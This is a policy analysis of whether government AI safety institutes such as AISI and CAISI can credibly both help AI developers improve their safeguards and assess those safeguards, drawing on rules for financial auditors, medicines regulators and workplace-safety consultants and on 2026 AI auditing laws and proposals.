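Before providing a service that management has requested and that might threaten their independence, auditors must confirm that the client has named someone with enough skill, knowledge or experience to oversee it. This person need not be able to do the work, but should be able to tell whether the result is reasonable and recognise a serious mistake. If the client has nobody suitable, GAO considers the auditor's independence impaired.

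This rule would be a problem for AI institutes on national security matters, where a developer may have nobody able to judge the advice. An institute under the Yellow Book could not give such a developer a list of laboratory techniques for a filter to block and then assess the filter, if the list counted as a requested service. It could still advise on the filter's software.

### Separate offices and the structural threat

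GAO treats all the offices and units of an audit organisation as one when judging independence, so a government auditor cannot solve the problem simply by having a different office give the advice. GAO does accept that keeping the advisers off the audit team can be a safeguard. This separation helps with moderate threats to independence, but it does not make a banned service acceptable.

Another safeguard is to have a second audit organisation evaluate the results of the advice, which is particularly useful when the advice has lasting effects. If auditors designed an accounting system that a city will use for ten years, outsiders may doubt their independence long after the design work ends. A different organisation can audit the areas the system affects while the original auditors continue with the rest.

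A structural threat arises when an auditor's place in government makes it hard to report objectively. For example, an auditor who works for the head of a housing programme will struggle to publish a finding that the programme is failing. Placing the auditor in a different branch or level of government can reduce this threat, as can having the legislature appoint and remove the head of the audit organisation.

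Auditors without such a position may still qualify if the law gives them all of the following protections. The audited body must not be able to abolish the audit organisation or interfere with its work and reports. The legislature must receive regular reports and be told why if the organisation's head is removed. The auditors must also control their own staffing and have access to the records and officials they need.

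AI developers are private companies, so they do not create a structural threat in the strict sense. GAO accepts that even auditors who work for an agency's management can be independent of outside parties, such as the agency's contractors, and AISI is similarly outside Anthropic's chain of command. The rules become relevant when the government wants something from the developers, such as investment or diplomatic prestige. AISI and CAISI are both part of government departments, so neither would meet GAO's standard for independence when reporting on something its own department wanted.

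The Yellow Book also covers auditors who are required by law to provide a service that compromises their independence. If they can neither refuse the work nor reduce the threat enough, they should disclose the threat and qualify their statement that they followed the standards. CAISI was instructed to assist American developers by the president, not by statute, but a similar disclosure would be appropriate in its reports. GAO treats disclosure as a last resort, which is a reason not to rely on it alone to make an institute's two roles compatible.

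The Yellow Book is a set of standards, so it shows what experienced public auditors consider prudent, but it is not evidence that audits following it are less biased.

### Advice before a medicine's approval

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) advises companies on how to test new medicines and later evaluates the same medicines when the companies apply to sell them. In July 2017 Emily O'Reilly, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry on her own initiative. Her *Strategic inquiry into pre‐submission activities organised by the European Medicines Agency* (2017) covered what the agency offers individual developers before they apply.

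The self-review problem here concerns evidence more than design. Suppose EMA's experts tell a company that a one-year trial measuring blood pressure will be enough, and the company spends three years and a lot of money on it. If the evaluators then decide the trial should have counted heart attacks instead, they have to reject evidence their own agency asked for. AISI and CAISI gave this kind of advice when they commented on the evidence Anthropic should require for its safeguards.

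Sideri wrote in a summary for the law firm Hogan Lovells that O'Reilly thought the contacts could lead the public to perceive some bias. Hirschler (2017) reported in *EU watchdog concerned drug agency EMA may be too close to companies* that the inquiry would also examine whether the contacts could influence approval decisions. The agency's director, Guido Rasi, replied to her letter at the end of August.

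The drug industry's European federation, EFPIA, defended the advice in *Early, transparent dialogue between regulators and the companies developing new medicines* (2017), calling it an essential part of drug development because approval procedures are so complex. The industry benefits from knowing what the regulator wants, but so do patients if the alternative is a badly designed trial that has to be repeated. Trials also expose volunteers to risk, so it is wasteful for a regulator to keep quiet about a flaw until the company applies for approval.

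The inquiry therefore concentrated on how to give advice fairly. EPF's *European Ombudsman Inquiry on EMA pre-submission activities*, a response from a patients' organisation, describes the inquiry's focus as transparency and how far the agency should use "firewalls". A firewall separates people within the agency so that those who advised a company do not evaluate its application. Evaluators should then be less reluctant to fault the advice, because it is not their own, although they may still hesitate to contradict colleagues. The drawback for rare diseases is that the agency may know only a few suitable experts and would have to leave some of them out of the evaluation.

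The European Ombudsman closed the case in July 2019 after deciding that no further inquiries were justified. A summary that November, titled "Ombudsman inquiry strengthens transparency and objectivity of EMA's assessment of new medicines", gives the Ombudsman's view of her own inquiry. Closing the case does not show that the advice had never affected a decision. Testing for such an effect would require comparing the agency's decisions on medicines it had advised on with its decisions on similar medicines it had not. The comparison would still be hard to interpret, because good advice should also lead to better applications and more approvals.

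### Free advice on workplace safety

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects American workplaces and can penalise employers who break its rules. Since 1975 it has also funded free advice, chiefly for smaller businesses. OSHA's *29 CFR 1908 Consultation Agreements* (2024) sets out how the two activities relate. State employees give the advice under agreements with OSHA, which pays 90% of most costs.

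Consultants visit only when an employer invites them. Suppose the owner of a furniture workshop asks for help with sawdust, and during the visit the consultant notices a saw without a guard. Although the owner didn't ask about the saw, the consultant must include it in the visit and say whether the hazard is serious. If it is, the two agree on a plan and a deadline for fixing it. The owner must also post a list of serious hazards where the workers can see it, for three working days or until the hazards are gone, whichever is later.

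The owner asks for advice voluntarily but must act on a serious finding. If the owner fits a guard in time, the visit leads to no penalty. If the owner misses the deadline and has no extension, the consultation manager must immediately notify the enforcement authority, which decides whether to act. If the danger is imminent, the owner must remove the workers' exposure to it at once, or the consultant must alert both the workers and the enforcement authority.

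The consultant's report and the employer's identity otherwise remain confidential. OSHA reasons that publishing either would damage the programme, presumably because employers would stop asking for help. Inspectors may not use the consultant's file to look for violations, except in a few cases, such as when the employer has left a serious hazard uncorrected.

The year before OSHA revised the rules, a proposal raised the issues of using the reports in enforcement and of employees' right to take part in visits and learn about hazards (OSHA, 2000). Under the current rules, OSHA can obtain a report if it independently finds reason to believe that the employer failed to correct a serious hazard, created the same hazard again or knowingly gave the programme false information.

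The programme has its own managers, and in states that enforce safety rules themselves, they must be separate from the managers who run inspections. Elsewhere, the consultants work for the state and the inspectors work for the federal government. Consultants can still suggest ways to correct hazards, explain the general form of a solution, train staff and return to check that the repair has worked.

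An inspector who visits later is not bound by what the consultant said. If the consultant overlooked a hazard, the employer cannot use that as a defence. If the employer followed the consultant's recommendations in good faith, OSHA may reduce the penalty to the minimum. Employers can therefore benefit from taking advice, but they cannot treat it as proof that the workplace is safe.

The separation has one large gap. A smaller employer that has a consultant examine the whole workplace, corrects all the hazards found and meets some other conditions can be exempted from routine inspections for at least a year. Inspectors still investigate imminent dangers, deaths, catastrophes and formal complaints. But for routine purposes, the consultant's findings partly replace the inspector's, and the consultant may have checked repairs that he or she recommended. The programme accepts some self-review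 to encourage employers to ask for help.

The evidence on results is encouraging but indirect. *Do Variations in State Consultation Programs Affect Construction Fatality Rates?* (2026) found that, among states that run their own enforcement, those with more consultation visits to construction firms had significantly lower construction fatality rates. The relationship was similar in states under federal enforcement, though not always statistically significant. States that pay for more visits may also take safety more seriously in other ways, so the visits may not explain the whole difference.

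OSHA's *On-Site Consultation Program* claims that the visits prevent more than 8,700 injuries and save the economy almost $1.5 billion a year. The saving is an estimate, not a measured result, because OSHA's analysis of the benefits relies on three economic models (OSHA, 2023). All this evidence is about whether advice makes workplaces safer, not whether separating consultants from inspectors makes inspections fairer. Since the separation applies across the country, there is no obvious group of states for comparison.

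### Legal powers and settled standards

Like these bodies, AI institutes are publicly funded, give advice meant to protect the public, and handle secrets that limit what they can publish. They may also have to choose both advisers and assessors from a small group of specialists, as EMA does.

The largest difference between these bodies and AISI is legal power. A drug company that dislikes EMA's advice still needs approval to sell its medicine, and an employer who never invites a consultant may still be inspected. The assessor therefore keeps its access even when the two roles are separated. AISI relies on developers' goodwill, so if it strictly separated help from assessment, a developer could accept the help and decline the assessment.

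The workplace programme would be especially hard to copy, because AISI has no enforcement branch to separate its advisers from. If AISI reports a serious hole in a filter, no rule requires the developer to fix it by a given date, and AISI cannot refer the matter to an authority with power over the company's safeguards. A similar duty to fix problems would need a law, or at least a firm commitment from developers. The requirement to tell workers about hazards would also need to change, since publishing an unfixed jailbreak would help attackers. AISI could instead announce that it had found a serious weakness and publish the details after the fix.

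Confidential advice also has different consequences when no inspector can follow it up. An inspector may independently find minor workshop hazards that OSHA's consultant did not disclose, but if AISI says nothing about a developer's safeguards, the public may have only the developer's account.

AI institutes also lack settled standards, so their testers have more room for unconscious bias than an inspector checking the unguarded saw has. The inspector can compare the saw with a written rule, and another inspector can repeat the comparison. Advisers and enforcers share a standard, although they do not share files, because the consultation rules define a serious hazard largely by what inspectors would class as a serious violation.

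Separating advice from assessment is more desirable for an AI institute than for a safety inspectorate because AI standards are weak, but it also has greater drawbacks because the institute's legal powers are weak. The public examples therefore count against the claim that a public body can never both advise and assess, but they give little assurance that an AI institute could do both credibly under its present arrangements.

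### When government should do the testing itself

The government could avoid the conflict by only advising and leaving testing to private firms. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examined which tests of advanced AI would suit that arrangement. It compared nine audit regimes, mostly in the United States, including aircraft certification, cyber security at nuclear power plants, approval of medical software and the audit of public companies' annual reports.

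Public bodies were more involved where the potential harm to outsiders was large, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive, and verifying a company's claims was expensive. Their involvement also depended on market concentration. In aviation, public bodies help develop the audit, collect the evidence and judge it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies judge the auditors.

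Stein and colleagues turn this pattern into three steps. They first ask how critical a test is on those measures. They then ask who has, or could acquire, the staff, expertise and access to run it, since efficiency matters more when a test is less critical. Finally, they assign the test to suitable auditors, who may be public, private or a mix of both. For instance, a government could run the most dangerous experiments itself and appoint private firms to check a developer's management procedures.

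For AI, they recommend that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests, especially those in which testers can see some or all of a model's inner workings. Private firms under public oversight may be more efficient at checking a company's governance and security, or at testing a model only through its inputs and outputs. AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards, with guardrails removed and internal rules visible, looks much more like the tests recommended for public bodies. By this reasoning, the government should keep the tests most closely connected with the help it gives developers, so handing all assessment to private firms would be a poor way to resolve the conflict.

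The recommendation is based on how industries work now. Stein and colleagues did not measure whether the nine regimes were effective, and they assume that audits work best when the auditor's characteristics fit the industry's risks. Regulators may have taken over aircraft testing for historical reasons or after accidents, and private auditors might have done it equally well. Still, sensitive information is a fairly strong reason for public testing whatever the history, as the British government argued in 2023.

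The study also recommends guaranteed access to models and funding from both public money and industry fees. Such fees need not recreate the accounting firms' problem, because a compulsory levy, paid whatever the findings, gives a developer much less influence than a contract it can cancel. Guaranteed access would matter more, since access is the main thing developers can now withhold.

Stein and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of people to audit advanced AI. CAISI's reported $10 million a year would cover 200 people at only $50,000 each, with nothing left for computing. Splitting its work between an adviser and an assessor would leave each with only part of that money.

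## Ways to separate help from assessment in AI

Premise 4 has a strong form, which bans an institute from both helping and assessing the same developer, and a weak form, which allows both with separation and disclosure. Several other remedies fall between the two, and each addresses some threats to independence but not others. Most need more experts than are available. In 2026 lawmakers and researchers included many of these remedies in laws and proposals for AI, mostly with private auditors in mind.

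### Whom the new rules bind

California became the first American state to regulate AI auditors when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. According to a legal summary published by Mondaq, the first, AB 1405, requires anyone in California who audits an AI system's controls for compliance with state law to register from January 2029. Auditors may not evaluate their own prior work or assign an audit to anyone who was responsible for its subject at the audited company within the past 12 months. The second law, SB 813, adds a voluntary tier of state-credentialed auditors, who must report annually on their methods and on funding that could affect their independence. Neither law requires developers to buy an audit, but a court may consider one in a lawsuit over harm caused by a model.

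AB 1405 bans auditors from evaluating their own work, as the accountants' rule against self-review does, but in less detail. To define its rule, the SEC needed a list of services and a distinction between recommending a control and designing it. AB 1405 also requires audit reports to include remedies for the weaknesses found. If a recommended remedy counted as prior work, an auditor could hardly audit the same company again, so California officials will presumably interpret the ban more narrowly.

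Article 37 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. In the 12 months before the audit, the auditor must not have sold the company non-audit services related to the matters under audit, and it must promise not to sell any such services for 12 months afterwards. The same auditor may not serve for more than ten years in a row.

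Evaluators have also begun to write rules for themselves. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, requires them to disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and bars their pay from depending on the results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes that standard and goes further. It urges AI auditors to keep assurance work strictly separate from consulting, as accounting firms must, and recommends restrictions on non-audit services.

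In November, a panel of four experts convened by Newsom recommended mandatory testing by independent, state-licensed auditors, Jefferson Public Radio reported.

| Rule or proposal | Status | Main limit on the assessor | Would it bind AISI or CAISI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1405 | Law, compulsory from 2029 | No evaluation of own prior work; 12-month bar on some former staff of the audited company | Probably not |
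| SB 813 | Law, voluntary | Yearly report on methods, governance and funding | Only if it applied for credentials |
| Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Law | No related services for 12 months before or after an audit | Only if a platform hired it |
| AEF-1 | Voluntary standard | Disclosure of conflicts; pay independent of results | Only if it adopted the standard |
| Brundage and colleagues | Proposal | Limits on consulting; cooling-off periods; public register of conflicts | Yes, if it acted as an auditor |
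| California panel | Proposal | Licences; possible assignment by the state | Aimed at private auditors |

AB 1405 probably does not apply to the institutes, because their tests do not check compliance with California law. A state also has little power to regulate a federal agency such as CAISI. Brundage and colleagues come closest to covering the institutes, because they include "government entities" among possible auditors. None of these rules currently requires an institute to separate its two roles, so the remedies below would apply to AISI or CAISI only if the institutes or their governments adopted them.

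### Disclosing ties

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. At the end of an assessment, an institute could state that it had recommended four changes to the filter, that the developer had made three of them, and that the same team then tested the result for two weeks. None of this would help an attacker. The institute could also state who chose the test questions and what access the developer had refused. Writing the statement would take a tester an hour or two.

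Brundage and colleagues recommend a public register of private auditors' affiliations and financial stakes, along with standard terms for their contracts. Developers and evaluators usually negotiate each contract separately and in confidence, and sometimes the public never learns who the evaluator was. OpenAI, however, has published excerpts from its agreements for pre-release testing.

Brundage and colleagues also propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lowest level, auditors take much of what the company tells them on trust. At the highest level, which is not yet feasible, they can rule out significant deception. An institute could use such a scale to show when a favourable finding relied on the developer's own records.

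Disclosing that an institute helped a developer does not make its assessment less biased. Disclosure mainly helps with independence in appearance, and even then, a reader who learns that AISI advised on a filter has little idea how far to discount its praise of that filter. The SEC raised the same objection to relying on disclosure alone in 2000. Disclosure is still worth having whatever else an institute does, and it may be enough when the institute has only reported a flaw and retested the repair, because outsiders can check part of that work.

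### Cooling-off periods

AB 1405's 12-month bar applies to people who move from a developer to an auditor. For example, someone who helped build a filter at OpenAI and joins AISI the next month might be assessing her own work. The Sarbanes–Oxley rule covers the opposite move, from the auditor to a senior financial job at the client. The concern there is that an AISI employee who hopes for a job at OpenAI, for instance, might avoid offending the company. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods in both directions.

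Barring new recruits from assessing their former employer would probably limit an institute less than it seems, because they could still assess other companies. Suppose an institute has 12 biosecurity testers, of whom two left Anthropic and two left OpenAI in the past year. It would still have ten testers available to assess either company. The bar would be much more limiting in a speciality with only two or three experts.

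A bar on leaving to join an assessed developer would be harder on the staff. An experienced tester may assess every major developer within a few years, so a 12-month wait before joining any of them would keep that tester out of the best-paid part of the field for a year. Many of AISI's staff have already taken a pay cut. The institute might have to pay people during the wait, or accept that some would never apply.

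The people who write the rules change jobs within the same small field. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Marta Ziosi and 12 others on putting California's AI safety law into practice, notes that one of its writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has since joined Anthropic and another has joined a California state agency. Cuéllar is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer and gave the company's response to the California panel. One of the report's advisers is now at OpenAI. These moves are not improper, but they suggest that few people would be eligible under a strict independence rule.

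Brundage and colleagues therefore allow exceptions, which auditors would have to justify and disclose prominently. A recent employee of a developer could work on an audit as a subcontractor with a narrow technical task, but could not lead it. They admit that a lead auditor might then lead in name only while the subcontractor does the work, and suggest making lead auditors sign their findings. They would also bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, while other team members would only have to disclose theirs.

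None of this addresses the help an institute gives. A tester who has never worked for a developer can still have advised it on its filter. To cover such help, the cooling-off period would have to apply to the institute itself, as Article 37 does to auditing firms. AISI worked on OpenAI's biological safeguards until August 2025. Under a 12-month rule, it could not have assessed them again until August 2026, by which time OpenAI had released GPT-5.5. Financial audits happen once a year, so an accounting firm misses only one or two during a 12-month gap. In AI, the same gap can last longer than the product, so an institute would in practice have to choose between helping a developer with a safeguard and assessing that safeguard.

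### Internal separation

An institute can keep both roles by having one team advise developers and another test their models, much like the firewall considered for Europe's medicines agency. This helps with self-review because the testers do not assess their own advice, but they probably learned the same methods as the advisers, and both teams would lose access if a developer took offence.

Separate teams for help and assessment would each need their own biologists, cyber specialists and other experts. An institute could need fewer people if it separated the roles for each company instead. Team A would help OpenAI and assess Anthropic, while Team B would help Anthropic and assess OpenAI. Accounting firms already do something similar when they sell consulting to companies that other firms audit. All the staff would stay skilled at both helping and assessing, and none would be idle while a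 colleague tested a filter.

That arrangement has its own weaknesses. Each team would judge the other's advice, so they might tacitly agree to go easy on each other. Both teams would also need to know both companies' secrets, which the companies may not like. And it would not work for subjects where the institute has only one real expert. Even so, it seems a sensible default for ordinary work on filters, and AISI could probably manage it in its larger fields. CAISI would find it harder because its budget is much smaller.

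### A second assessor for jointly designed safeguards

If an institute has helped design a safeguard, having a separate internal team assess it is not enough to make the assessment independent. The auditors' rules treat such design work as a banned service, and the Yellow Book regards all the offices of an audit organisation as one. AB 1405 would ban private auditors from evaluating their own prior work, so a customer they had helped would need another auditor for that work. An institute could voluntarily follow the same rule by having someone outside the institute assess any safeguard it helped design.

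This remedy addresses the institute's reluctance to fault its own advice. If the second assessor uses different methods, the remedy also addresses some of the institute's blind spots. It applies only to the safeguard in question, and judging by the public evidence, AISI and CAISI would rarely need it at present.

A second assessor may be hard to find. AISI and CAISI could assess each other's projects, but they have often worked on the same safeguards together, as they did for Anthropic. The events of September 2026 also showed that one government can delay the other's access. Private evaluators rarely have the secret knowledge needed to judge a filter against nuclear or biological weapons. For those subjects, the only realistic outside assessor may be one with a conflict of interest. An assessment that clearly discloses the conflict is then better than no outside assessment.

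According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators called in a letter for developers to admit several evaluation groups. Each group would have the same access as the company's own safety staff and keep full editorial control of its findings. A developer could then no longer rely on one friendly assessor, though it could still choose which groups to invite and quote the most favorable findings.

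### Private auditors and the paying client

Handing assessment to private firms would let AISI and CAISI concentrate on helping. One objection is that the firms would be paid by the companies they assess, a problem that publicly funded institutes mostly avoid. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California assemblymember involved in both of the state's auditor laws, says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares the arrangement to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could effectively shop for the rating they wanted.

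Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors, but they accept much of this objection. They think it is not enough to stop an auditor's pay from depending on the result, because the auditor may still believe that its next contract depends on it. Other industries often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An auditor that earned all its fees equally from five AI developers would get 20% from each, and would have to earn half its income elsewhere to bring each share down to 10%. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, which is realistic but would let auditors depend more on each developer.

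Siegel-Singh responds to the paying-client problem by proposing that companies and governments pool the money that pays evaluators, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. An auditor who criticised one developer would then not risk losing that developer's fee. This works well for fees if contributions are compulsory, but a voluntary pool would shrink whenever a developer disliked the findings and left. Even with a well-designed pool, the auditor would still need developers to provide access to models, roughly as AISI does now. Private auditing with pooled fees could add more assessors, but they would be no freer from developers than a public institute is.

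Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors should draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without a good reason. Financial auditors can do something similar by qualifying or disclaiming an opinion. An AI institute could adopt this rule without a new law by publishing a short notice whenever a developer released a major model without letting the institute test it. That would give developers somewhat more reason to allow testing, but it would also annoy the companies whose goodwill the institute relies on.

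### Assignment by the state

The California panel wants the state to consider assigning auditors to evaluations, so that developers no longer choose their own. Random assignment stops a developer from rewarding leniency with repeat business, and it was one part of the reform in Gujarat that made pollution auditors much more honest. According to Jefferson Public Radio, the panel also proposed a surcharge on the fees that developers pay auditors, with the money going to a public computing service. Developers would apparently still pay the auditors.

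Having the state assign auditors works best when many are qualified. Suppose only five firms can test safeguards against biological misuse. If one helped design the filter being tested and another has just hired the engineer who built it, the state must choose among the remaining three. If two of those are busy, only one firm is left. Officials would also have to know about such ties, so assignment depends on good disclosure.

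State assignment of assessors would change less for a public institute such as AISI than for a private auditor, because AISI does not compete for contracts. AISI would benefit more from a duty on developers to accept whichever assessor the state sends, which would remove most of its dependence on developers for access. But if the state always sent AISI, the institute would still be assessing safeguards it had helped to improve.

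Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy the law, and that assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. If audits were compulsory, a developer that now voluntarily shows AISI an unfinished safeguard to improve it might show an assigned auditor only the finished one. This is a reason to keep some voluntary help alongside any compulsory assessment, preferably with different people doing each.

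### Licensing by an institute

The Frontier Act, a bill in Congress, would write testing requirements into federal law. Someone has to decide which auditors are good enough to do the testing. CAISI might be a natural choice to license them because it knows the subject better than most agencies, but licensing would create a new conflict of interest if CAISI kept helping developers with their safeguards.

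CAISI helped OpenAI repair two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent. Suppose a private auditor licensed by CAISI later tests the same product and finds that a repair CAISI recommended has left a hole. The auditor would have to publish a finding that embarrasses the agency that can take away its licence. Developers would have less power over the auditor, but CAISI would have a good deal. Although CAISI would not be reviewing its own advice directly, the auditor reviewing it would need CAISI's approval to stay in business.

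Less obviously, CAISI could favour auditors who use its methods, and those auditors would share its blind spots. Given the administration's support for American developers, an auditor with a reputation for harsh findings might worry about having its licence renewed even if CAISI had never worked on the product. Congress could avoid most of these problems by having the licences issued by a body that plays no part in repairing safeguards. In California the Government Operations Agency, an administrative body, keeps the register. Brundage and colleagues suggest a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have to approve its standards. Either way, the licensing body would need some staff who could recognise a bad test, and it would have to recruit them from the institutes, the auditors or the developers.

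### A separate regulator

Liam Byrne's committee in the House of Commons proposed a larger change on 18 November 2026. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found ten gaps in Britain's protection against AI risks, including the lack of any statutory power to gain access to models. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator, distinct from AISI. As described in the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the regulator could do the following:

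- require independent verification of developers' safety claims
- pause high-risk training and testing
- delay or prohibit the deployment of a model
- suspend services whose risks nobody can control.

The committee's reasons mainly concern AISI's lack of power. It pointed out that AISI is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the public and company assessments of a model differ. Developers told the MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but each company applies its own threshold and judges its own compliance. The committee also thought that ministers answerable to Parliament should decide what risks society accepts, with AISI supplying the technical evidence and the regulator enforcing the ministers' decisions.

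The committee called AISI's work "invaluable" and wanted it protected and strengthened. None of its reasons for a separate regulator is that helping developers has compromised AISI's tests. Its report therefore gives little support to the audit analogy, since someone could agree with the whole report and still think that AISI should keep both helping and assessing developers.

A regulator would deal with dependence far better than the milder remedies, because a developer could no longer keep a model from its assessor without breaking the law. But self-review could become a bigger problem. Suppose AISI advises a developer on a filter, then reports to the regulator that the filter is strong, and the regulator allows the release on the basis of that report. AISI's opinion of its own advice would then have legal force. The regulator could require independent verification only in such cases, which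 would give the second-assessor rule legal backing.

The new body would also compete for staff. If it mostly ordered tests and enforced the results, it would need lawyers and inspectors more than people who can break a filter. But it would still need at least a few specialists in each major area of risk to judge what AISI told it, just as an auditor's client must be able to judge the auditor's recommendations.

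ControlAI, a campaign group, has proposed the opposite arrangement, in which AISI becomes the regulator. That would require fewer experts and give AISI power over access. It would also put advice, assessment and enforcement in one body, so AISI would decide whether a company may rely on a safeguard that AISI had helped to fix. Developers might also share less with an adviser that could stop their next release. America's workplace-safety programme limits a similar risk by keeping most consultants' files from inspectors.

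The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* is more cautious. It accepts that a new regulator for the most advanced AI may eventually be needed, but notes a debate about whether to wait, since safety standards are still immature. Ministers might hold powers in the meantime. That would be quicker to arrange, but it would give the decisions to politicians who also want the developers' investment.

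The government does not appear to have replied formally to the committee yet, and departments normally have two months to do so. Its earlier statements suggest different answers. In April 2026 Narayan told Parliament that "the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use", meaning by the existing regulators of hospitals, banks and so on. By October he was promising to "legislate wherever necessary" (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, complained in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that his plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

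A week after the speech, the government tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) read it as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a narrower measure to help the government understand AI-related cyber incidents and prevent others, with the details left to later legislation. If Smith is right, the amendment could provide the access AISI lacks without creating a new regulator.

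The Prime Minister's announcements of 30 November came after the committee's report but did not respond to it. Downing Street said he would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI but did not mention a new regulator.

### An outright ban

An institute could comply with a ban on combining help and assessment by giving up either one. If it stopped helping, it would still discover jailbreaks whenever it tested a safeguard, so the ban would need an exception for reporting them to the developer, and probably for recommending repairs. With those exceptions, the ban would closely resemble the rules for financial auditors and would prohibit almost nothing that AISI and CAISI have publicly described doing to particular safeguards.

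If the institute instead stopped assessing, the work would pass to private auditors, who charge fees and lack secret information. A government could also split the institute in two. That would remove the institute's motive to defend its own advice and would look better to outsiders than any internal arrangement. But both halves could still miss the same flaws if they hired people with similar training, and both would still be under ministers who want things from developers.

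British ministers have defended combining the roles on practical grounds. In January 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that close collaboration with AI companies had enabled AISI to test more than 30 models and was "the best way to proceed", according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). The minister added that companies were using AISI's findings to strengthen their safeguards. This argument has some merit while access is voluntary, because help is much of what AISI can offer in return. It would be much weaker if Parliament gave AISI or a regulator a legal right to test models. Experts would still be scarce, which would justify delaying a split while more people are trained, but not keeping the roles together permanently.

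On present evidence, the strong form of premise 4 goes too far. A ban would remove the threat of self-review more completely than any other threat, but where the institute has helped design the safeguard, a second assessor would remove most of that threat with far fewer drawbacks. Dependence on access is probably the more serious threat, and addressing it requires legal powers rather than a ban. The weak form is easier to defend, though jointly designed safeguards need a second assessor as well as separation and disclosure.

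Better evidence could change that judgement. An independent team could test 20 safeguards that an institute had passed as strong, half of which the institute had helped to improve. If the team broke the safeguards the institute had helped with far more often than the others, and the two groups were otherwise similar, the institute's help would be distorting its assessments. If this happened even when separate staff had given the help, there would be a good case for a ban. Nobody seems to have run such a comparison, and only the developers could currently give an outside team the access it would need.
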